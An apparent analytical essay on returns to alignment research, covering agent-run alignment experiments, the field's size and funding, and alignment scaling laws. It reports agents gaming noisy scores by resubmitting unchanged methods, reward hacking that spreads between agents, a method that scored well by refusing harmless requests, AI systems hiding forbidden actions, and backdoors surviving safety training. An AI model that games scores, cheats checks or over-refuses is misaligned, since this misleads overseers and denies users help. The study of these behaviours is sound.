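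Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe how models think. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text was going better.

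Most of Lindsey's reasons are about why the work is needed. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions forbade. Investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

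The change therefore isn't clear evidence that returns to the older research had fallen. A team may leave a productive line of work because another has become more urgent. Each interpretability discovery could even have become more valuable while remaining just as hard to make. Anthropic already bases monitors for its working systems on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

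The earlier work may still have been useful. Natural language autoencoders also compress activations and rebuild them, but use a written description in place of a list of patterns. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the study that found simple methods as good as sparse autoencoders, is also one of the lead researchers on natural language autoencoders. People who know why a method failed may be well placed to find a better one.

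### How to measure a tool's effect

Furman and Stern's ideal experiment would assign discoveries at random to different institutions and compare what other scientists did with them. An alignment funder could run a similar experiment with tools by taking twenty promising methods that exist only as untidy research code, choosing ten at random, and paying engineers to turn them into documented, tested software. After two years, independent judges would compare how many groups had used each method, how varied their questions were, and whether their findings held up on new AI models. The last two comparisons would help detect a popular tool that had narrowed the field.

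Without an experiment, researchers could look for accidents like the three cell collections. If Neuronpedia added a batch of open models because someone donated computing power, researchers could compare work on those models with work on similar ones it hadn't added. The comparison would fail if the site picked the models that people were already most eager to study.

Neither study would settle whether a tool makes an additional researcher more productive. That requires varying the tool and the number of people separately. Teams of two and teams of four could search AI models for planted flaws, with half of each group using the tool. The results might look like this:

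| | Team of two | Team of four | Added by two more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10 flaws | 15 flaws | 5 flaws |
| With the tool | 14 flaws | 24 flaws | 10 flaws |

*Invented results for an experiment on tools and team size.*

Here the tool doubles the number of extra flaws found when two more people join a team. If teams of four with the tool had found 19 flaws, the tool would still have helped everyone, but two more people would have raised the total by five with or without it.

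Such an experiment would be expensive. If results for similar teams typically varied by about 5 flaws, it would need roughly 125 teams, or 375 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table. That is a lot to recruit from a field of a few thousand at most, and comparing separate teams would not show how much duplication a tool prevents across the whole field. AI agents are cheaper to study in large numbers, and researchers have already tested what happens when a group of them loses its shared forum for results.

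## AI agents as alignment researchers

A laboratory can add five AI agents to a problem in minutes, give another team the same problem with one thing changed, and compare the results. Funders cannot do this with human researchers, so experiments with agents are the closest thing alignment has to a trial in which someone adds research effort at will.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The experiments show how a team's best result improves as it tries more methods. Chen and colleagues never varied the number of agents while holding everything else fixed, so we learn more about returns to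 total effort than about crowding.

### What the agents did

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first surveyed the literature on the fault. Each of the five agents then chose a method, described it in a short paper, and wrote a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger AI. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result and the code went onto a shared forum. A leaderboard ranked every method, so an agent could extend the best one instead of starting again. Teams worked for up to 48 hours and typically scored about 150 methods.

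Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

The team tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 28% but the geometric mean is 20%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero.

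A significant drop in general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following disqualified a method, so a method could not win by ruining the model. However, this check caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points, and the winning methods lowered instruction-following on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. The top method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The best methods also held up on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the researchers' Petri audits.

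### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to write 30 ideas for methods on the same benchmarks, covering seven of the faults. Participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea but could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

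The comparison favours the agents because they learned from every score, while the humans had only one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and a human researcher cost $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one idea that takes a human eight hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips that trained the models, but human ideas need chips too.

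Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared AI agents with humans who could run experiments. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a small version of the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $22 an hour including computing.

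The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, neither of which the agents had worked on. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no significant improvement. Newer agents have come closer to being useful at production scale. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to raise an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released model scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults that the agent was trying to fix.

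### Most of the improvement comes early

Averaged over the ten faults, a team's best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. A method from that quarter therefore added about twelve times as much, on average, as one from later in the run.

Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with all ten faults combined in one score:

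| Time since start | Best score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The smaller model's score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, like a logarithm. The larger model's score nearly doubled between the first and third days, then did not improve over the next 112 submissions. Averaging many runs can produce a smooth curve that hides jumps like this one.

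Safety may level off sooner than the score. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard for two faults. For deception, where a lower rating is safer, the untrained model was rated 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, a method near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Moving from the middle to the top brought no measurable gain. The models may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been unable to get much safer. Four methods per fault are too few to rule out slow logarithmic gains.

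### Why the best of many attempts rises slowly

A flattening curve needs neither crowding nor harder problems. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, and the team keeps only the best:

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain per extra attempt since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.011 |
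| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0008 |

The reason is that a new attempt helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. Among n attempts of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a record. Its expected contribution is:

marginal return = (1/n) × average margin by which a new record beats the old one

If the margin by which a new record beats the old one stays the same as the record rises, the marginal return after n attempts is proportional to 1/n and total returns grow logarithmically. This happens when the quality of attempts follows an exponential distribution. Under a normal distribution the margin shrinks, so marginal returns fall slightly faster than 1/n. If a few attempts are far better than the rest, the margin grows with the record and marginal returns fall more slowly than 1/n.

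Owen Cotton-Barratt derived the same logarithmic returns from problems of varying difficulty. Here returns fall even though the problem never changes and the agents don't interfere with each other, but in a historical record the fall would look like depletion. Drug development has a similar effect, since existing drugs raise the standard that new ones must meet.

The model matches one point on Chen's average curve. If a typical method does no better than the untrained model, a quarter of 150 independent attempts should produce about 81% of the final gain, close to the 80% observed. But many other processes could produce the same point, and the agents' attempts were not independent.

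Selecting the best of many methods also rewards luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurements were noisy, the winner would still appear 2.65 standard deviations better than average. Some agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

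### Attempts that build on one another

The 1/n rule fails when each attempt starts from the best result so far. Suppose an attempt changes that result by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the team keeps the change only if it helps. One agent then gains 0.40 per round on average, and the hundredth round brings as much as the first. If several agents work at once, all starting from the same result, the team keeps only the best of their changes. The arrangement of 100 attempts then matters enormously:

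| Arrangement of 100 attempts | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 100 rounds | 0.40 | 40 |
| 5 agents, 20 rounds | 1.17 | 23 |
| 10 agents, 10 rounds | 1.54 | 15 |
| 100 agents, 1 round | 2.51 | 2.5 |

This example has crowding but no depletion. Doubling the team from five to ten raises progress per round by only 32%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. Larger teams still finish sooner, so they might be the better choice before a deadline. They would also do better if they could combine several agents' improvements in one round, which this example doesn't allow.

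Real agents don't keep improving at a steady rate. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working for longer, four working separately, and teams of four that could see one another's solutions, all with the same budget. The tasks were in programming and model training, not alignment. Four separate agents beat the single agent on three of the four tasks, the opposite of what the table predicts. All three arrangements eventually stalled. As an agent's history grew, it made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one.

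Tan and colleagues then erased everything except the best solution and let fresh agents continue from it. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team that carried on gained 1.4%, while one that restarted gained 9.2% at about 60% of the cost. So the stall was partly due to the agents. But the gains from successive restarts on that problem fell from 11.2% to 4.8% to 1.7%, as one would expect if the easy improvements were running out.

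Chen's agents began each attempt with a fresh session, though they kept notes on what they had tried. Long sessions are therefore less likely to explain why their scores flattened.

### What the forum and the survey added

To test which parts of their system mattered, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy work with one part missing. The full team closed 23.3% of the gap. Without the forum and leaderboard, the five agents couldn't see one another's results and closed 17.1%. Two other teams had no internet access. The one with a saved literature survey closed 29.4%, and the one without a survey closed 20.7%.

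Sharing results appeared to raise the output of the same five agents by more than a third, but each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues saw larger differences between repeats of the same run. The team with a saved survey and no internet did six points better than the full team, though losing the internet is unlikely to have helped it that much. The forum's apparent effect is no larger than that six-point gap.

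Other experiments suggest that the value of sharing depends on how agents do it. Wen and colleagues found in their development runs that agents made better use of one another's findings when they could browse copies in their own workspace than when they had to search a database. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up programs for graphics chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared experience and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.3% to 34% less time than those from agents that only shared experience. Zhou, Song and colleagues warn that sharing without such roles can make agents settle on one approach too early.

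Equipment also matters. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents learn to control physical robots and copy successful training recipes from one another. Adding agents greatly reduced the time to find a good recipe, but each new agent came with its own robot. The result therefore measures the combined effect of adding agents and robots, as with researchers and tools in biology.

### Agents that all try the same thing

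When Chen's agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they tried had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The agents mostly adopted whatever approach dominated the literature.

Concentrating on one method can make sense, since the most promising approach deserves the most attempts. The agents also didn't always stick with one method. On jailbreaks, they switched to a different kind of training about halfway through because it was scoring better.

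Chen and colleagues tried to diversify the agents' methods by giving each of the five a different human idea to start from. They ran seven such teams on jailbreaks, seven in which all the agents shared one human idea, and seven with no human idea. The varied teams started with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were about as concentrated as a team with 92% of its methods from one family and 8% from another. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to mean much.

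Wen and colleagues had found the opposite. Their nine agents improved faster and scored higher when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as high as the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The results may differ because a vague direction leaves an agent more room than a finished proposal does. The tasks and models also differed, and Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so chance could have affected their result more.

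A new kind of method can help more than many extra attempts at an old one. In another experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited one team of agents to ordinary training on example answers, with any examples it could construct. That team tried more methods than any other but closed only 4.5% of the gap. Another team, which could also train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7%. In the model of independent draws, raising the average attempt by one standard deviation helps as much as going from 100 attempts to about 2,700.

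Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. When a judge rejected proposals that seemed too obvious, the winning method for power seeking scored about as well as before and was much safer in the Petri audit. The winning method for sycophancy scored better than before but did worse in the audit.

### Research that nobody can score

All these experiments depend on a score that a computer can calculate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research has no such score. Somebody has to judge whether a test on today's models is evidence about a more capable one, and then estimate from many imperfect results whether that model is safe to release. People can make systematic errors on such tasks, and so can an AI trained to satisfy their judgement.

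Other sciences correct such mistakes over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, the company developing it may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and they can produce far more research than people have time to check.

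Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n studies is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of studies = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between studies (ρ) is 0.2, ten studies provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred provide as much as 4.8, and no number provides more than five would. After the first few dozen, another study by the same kind of agent adds almost nothing. The extra studies could also do harm, because a reader who counted all hundred as independent would be far too confident in the conclusion.

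Human researchers share assumptions too, and nobody has measured ρ for either group. But the argument is a reason to value a researcher who thinks differently from the agents, even if that researcher is less productive.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

A forum where agents share discoveries can also spread bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code to fool the test, which the instructions forbade.

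Only 7% of agents using one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway, perhaps because they could still see working code in the record.

Larger teams are more likely to include an agent that starts cheating on its own. If each agent has an independent 7% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one cheating is 25% in a team of four and 69% in a team of sixteen. If cheating can then spread between agents, adding an agent may lower the output of all the others, so the marginal return can be negative.

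Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six others. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings that the test was faulty. Three rounds after the first cheating, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. In small teams, two warnings nearly eliminated cheating.

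The problem isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

In Chen's study, a monitor checked the code before anything reached the leaderboard, and only one of the 39 cheats made the top three. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

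### What one more human adds

One more person proposing training methods for faults that already have good benchmarks seems to add little, because agents can do that job instead. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a human idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the results were about the same.

People who decide what the agents should aim for may become more valuable. When a team of agents tried to raise its score on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed only 2% on a second benchmark the agents hadn't seen and worsened the score on a third. People who build the missing benchmarks make every method the agents try afterwards more useful.

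In another example, from the week-long runs, one method for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.0, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6. It did so partly by making the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this and added a check that disqualified the method. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model that appeared much safer.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws a similar conclusion. He expects agents to automate experiments fairly soon, because they require much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. He groups choosing what to measure with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. Automating experiments therefore raises the priority of work that complements them, especially developing better measures of alignment.

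Engineers who have used research agents in industry describe the same shift. According to *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), agents saved about eight engineer-weeks across two systems, and people moved from running experiments to designing evaluations and choosing directions. The agents could not reliably question whether they were pursuing the right measure.

How much more valuable agents make a researcher depends on how long it takes to check the agents' work. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 hours to design and 80 hours to carry out. If agents take over the 80 hours, the researcher can complete five projects in the time that one used to take. If checking the results takes 20 hours per project, the number falls to 2.5, and if it takes 80 hours, the researcher gains nothing. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect checking to get harder as agents produce more complex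 research.

The advantage may also be temporary. Cotton-Barratt suggests ways to automate conceptual research, such as building benchmarks for it, and thinks this would probably be good if people can manage it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents that design their own measures could introduce flaws that carry over into every later study. People may also crowd into evaluation design as agents take over their other work, which would lower the return to each newcomer. Someone who needs three years of training before contributing therefore has to guess which tasks agents will still do badly when the training ends.

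## The growth of the human alignment field

The argument from neglectedness depends on how many people work on alignment and how fast that number is growing. Nobody knows how many there are, whereas an AI company knows how many agents it has put on a problem.

### Counting the field

The main public counts come from Stephen McAleese, who lists organisations and adds up estimates of their full-time staff. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese 2022) counted about 300 people in technical AI safety, which includes alignment and neighbouring subjects such as AI security, and about 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese 2025) put the two groups at about 600 and 500.

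Technical staff grew by 26% a year and the whole field by 40%, according to these figures. McAleese's longer record, from 2010 to 2025, shows slower growth, with the number of technical organisations rising by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* reports that McAleese's earlier model had put the growth of technical staff at 28%.

The 21% growth estimate is probably too low. McAleese's spreadsheet has one staff figure for each organisation, so a company that started with 3 safety researchers in 2021 and now has 40 is counted as having had 40 since 2021. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The spreadsheet also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. If the number of technical staff kept growing at 21%, it would reach nearly 800 by December 2026.

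### How the count changes with the boundary

Company teams are hard to count from outside. McAleese lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about a seventh of the technical total. He classifies all 40 at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, but other teams there work on alignment training and on AI agents that do research, so that count is probably too low. Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated company staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

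Some people on the list are not researchers. The technical total includes 20 at MATS, which trains newcomers, and 18 at Constellation, which runs a shared workplace. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed non-technical staff worked on the relevant risks. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the list undercounted its technical staff, giving 10 when there were about 18.

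Universities are the largest gap in McAleese's count. One commenter told him that counting people at AI safety organisations leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that, and suggested he look at Chinese research institutes. McAleese agreed that his figure is a proxy, and he suspects that safety research has grown faster in academia than at the specialist organisations.

The size of the field depends mostly on how much we count research done for other reasons. Suppose 10,000 academics study related subjects, such as how to make AI models robust to unusual inputs. If each contributes 2% as much to alignment as a specialist, they add the equivalent of 200 people to the 600 specialists, for a total of 800. If each contributes 50% as much, they add 5,000, and the total is 5,600, seven times as large. People who know the field well disagree about how much to count this work,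 because some think the core problems need someone's full attention and others expect the mathematical ideas to come from academics with the freedom to follow them.

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for other work in its solvability score. If outsiders already do most of the useful work, doubling the number of specialists will solve a smaller share of the problem, so the solvability score should be lower. Including outsiders, such as academics, in the headcount also works, but keeping the lower solvability score as well would count them twice.

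The number of alignment publications has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Posts and preprints rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, an increase of more than 80% a year. More researchers may have started to publish, or to use the word "alignment" for work they were already doing, so progress per researcher probably grew less than publications per researcher.

### What growth of 24% a year would do

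Suppose research effort grows by 24% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical organisations. Under logarithmic returns the marginal return is k/E, where E is total effort to date. After a long period of steady growth, E also rises by 24% a year, so:

marginal return next year = marginal return this year ÷ 1.24

Under the logarithmic curve, the marginal return falls by 19% a year and halves in about 3.2 years. If crowding is the only problem and λ is 0.75, the marginal return is proportional to S^(−0.25), where S is current staff, so it falls by about 5% a year and halves in 13 years. After six years, a newcomer would add 28% as much as today under the logarithmic curve and 72% as much under crowding alone.

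The gap is so wide that a decent measure of output would settle the matter within a few years. Without one, the best opportunity is a sudden change in numbers. At 24% growth, a field of 600 people has about 2,800 researcher-years behind it. If new money raised the staff to 3,000 at once and they then stayed level, the two explanations would give quite different histories:

| | Marginal return straight after the jump | Later |
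|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | unchanged | half after 11 months, a quarter after 2.8 years |
| Crowding alone, λ = 0.75 | down by a third | no further fall |

*What a newcomer would add if a field of 600 researchers grew fivefold overnight.*

Researchers could also measure duplication directly by recording how often two teams report nearly the same result within a few months. Such duplicates should make up a larger share of results when more people are working at the same time. If an area were being depleted, teams of similar skill would need more hours each year to solve problems from its published lists, even if few people worked in it. In the cleanest test, a training programme would randomly assign some of its fellows to crowded or empty topics, and judges would score the work without knowing which topics were crowded.

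All these comparisons have become harder to interpret since AI agents began running experiments, because a researcher's output can now rise from year to year for reasons unrelated to crowding or depletion.

### Plenty of applicants, too few mentors

Many people want to join the field. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives acceptance rates of 1–5% for programmes of this kind and about 3% for Pivotal's own, which has had 129 fellows in seven cohorts. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Fellowships across the field were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of technical staff. Some people attend several programmes and others leave, but if even a quarter of those graduates joined the technical field, it would nearly double in a year.

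The field lacks people to supervise junior researchers. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations have so few experienced researchers that they select only juniors who can already work alone. An organisation with money, an open post and several hundred applicants can therefore still hire nobody. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for.

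Mentors and junior researchers are complementary inputs. Suppose a mentor produces 2 units of research a year and can supervise two juniors, who each produce 1 unit with supervision and 0.2 without. In a field with 100 mentors and 300 juniors, 100 juniors have no supervisor, so one more junior adds only 0.2 units. One more mentor adds 3.6 units, 2 from their own research and an extra 0.8 from each of the two juniors they supervise. The argument from neglectedness assigns a single value to an additional researcher, so it can't represent this eighteenfold difference.

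Some of the crowding is temporary, because junior researchers eventually become mentors. But if that takes five years, a field that triples its intake in one year will be short of supervisors for most of the period in which many of these researchers expect the most dangerous systems to arrive.

Computing power is easier to buy than access to the strongest models. MATS gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. Outsiders can query the strongest models but generally can't read their activations or retrain them, so they study smaller open models. An additional interpretability researcher may therefore contribute more inside a leading company than outside it, even with the same skills and budget.

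Funders are short of staff too. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He says they pass over promising projects because they don't have time to assess them. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money, but it doesn't fund whole groups of projects because of constraints on its position. Some of the best remaining opportunities may be projects its grantmakers have seen but could not support.

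### The money expected from AI companies

This small group may soon have far more to distribute. In October Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Anthropic listed in November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out where the donations would come from:

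| Source | Approximate value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | no timetable for distributing it |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $23 billion | many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $53 billion | paid in shares |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | not legally binding; recipients undecided |

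*Values at share prices between $83 and $95, in November 2026.*

Canelakes put the total, excluding the founders, at about $144 billion on 23 November. This was $12 billion less than four days earlier, because all of it is in shares.

None of the donors has said how much will go to AI safety, let alone alignment. Anthropic's announced gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Alignment will also compete with global health and animal welfare, which appeal to many of the same donors.

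Even 5% of the $144 billion, spent on technical alignment research over ten years, would come to $720 million a year. At $300,000 per researcher, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for 2,400 people, four times McAleese's count of technical researchers.

Whether the field could use the money is less certain. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster. Such growth takes time. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team over the same period, but expanding much faster could lead to worse decisions.

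The expected money affects the value of joining the field now. Under Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem with a deadline, an extra year of work is worth less if the field will be much larger before the deadline. Donations that start in 2027 and take years to produce experienced researchers would reduce the value of today's work on the AI systems of the 2040s much more than the value of today's work on those of 2028. But someone who becomes a good mentor or grantmaker before the money arrives could be more valuable because of it.

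### Crowded and empty areas

The field's total also hides large differences between its parts. McAleese put each technical organisation into one category, and adding up the active ones gives:

| Area | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of what models can and will do | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) | 11 |
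| Alignment of many interacting AI systems | 11 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 8 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 4 |

*September 2025. A mixed category has another 210 people.*

One more researcher would increase the number of people working on interpretability by 0.8%, or the number working on monitoring models' written reasoning by 25%. If doubling the number of researchers solved the same share of each problem, the person who joined the monitoring work would do about thirty times as much good as the one who joined interpretability.

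The real difference is surely smaller. Large organisations work on several subjects, so researchers at Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute, which supplies half of the evaluations total, may study written reasoning without being counted in that row. An area may also be small because people tried it and left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on the list, closed its research programme in 2024 and turned to advocacy. If it hadn't, agent foundations would have 18 people instead of 8. Either its researchers had learned that the problems were too hard to solve in the time available, which would be a reason to stay away, or they left good problems that nobody is now working on.

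The effect of neglecting a research area also depends on how it relates to the others. If two research programmes are different routes to the same result, society can safely neglect the worse one. But if AI systems need both good goals and resistance to attack, neglecting either limits the value of work on the other. AI security looks like an area that the others depend on in this way. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board have called for information security skills, yet few training programmes teach them.

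### Returns to research on machine-learning algorithms

Nobody has fitted an idea production function to alignment, because there is no measure of progress to fit it to. The nearest field that has one is research on algorithms, where progress can mean needing less computing power to reach the same performance. In the version of the equation for percentage growth, with crowding exponent λ and difficulty exponent β, a steady rise in research effort gives:

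r = λ ÷ β = doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort

Erdil and his colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with computer vision in between. Forethought, the institute where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, has used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6 in its models of AI progress. Both groups care about r because AI systems that improved their own algorithms could make progress faster and faster if r were above 1.

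Such a range doesn't even tell us whether returns rise or fall. If efficiency grows in proportion to total effort raised to the power r, then doubling total effort changes the efficiency gained from one more researcher-year as follows:

| r | Marginal return after total effort doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.66 |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 3.6 | × 6.1 |

Measured in doublings of efficiency, the marginal return halves in every row, as it did with transistors. With a higher r, the return starts higher but still halves each time.

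The estimates also give only the ratio of λ to β, so a field with severe crowding and slow depletion can look the same as one with little crowding and fast depletion. They depend, too, on whom we count as a researcher and how much of the progress we attribute to computing power. Alignment researchers have the further problem that they can't measure progress simply by running a new program and seeing how much faster it is.

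### A problem that grows with the models

Research on algorithms has a target that stays put. Alignment researchers may have to work harder each year to make new models as safe as the old ones, as crop breeders must when pests evolve. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure this:

B = a × N^α

N is a model's capability, which its size roughly approximates. B is the alignment burden, the amount of data or computing that a given training method needs to reduce one kind of failure to a fixed level. The constant a sets the burden's starting level, and the exponent α determines how fast it grows with N. If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to N, the burden takes up a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. If the budget grows as N^0.8, the threshold falls to 0.8.

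Canale estimated α for five cases, mostly on Qwen2.5 models that ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters:

| Failure to correct | α | Burden for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | × 0.9 |
| Stated willingness to behave dangerously | 0.48 | × 3.0 |
| Attacks on small text classifiers | 0.60 | × 4.0 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | × 7.8 |
| Planted backdoor | undetermined | – |

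The classifiers came from another model family, Pythia, and their exponent has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The sycophancy result is too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below 1. A backdoor is hidden bad behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Trainers removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples when they knew the phrase, but it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when they didn't.

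These results are encouraging for failures that people can already see, and for models far smaller than the leading ones. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. In the Qwen models, the burden for false answers and for dangerous dispositions grew faster at larger sizes, with slopes approaching 1.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. When several risks grow at different rates, the fastest-growing one eventually makes up most of the total. Suppose a small model needs 90 units of work on a risk that grows with model size with an exponent of 0.5, and 10 units on one with an exponent of 1.2. The total work at first grows with an exponent of 0.57. A model 1,000 times as large would need 427 times as much work, whereas extrapolating from the initial exponent would predict only about 50 times as much. By then the exponent would have risen to 1.15.

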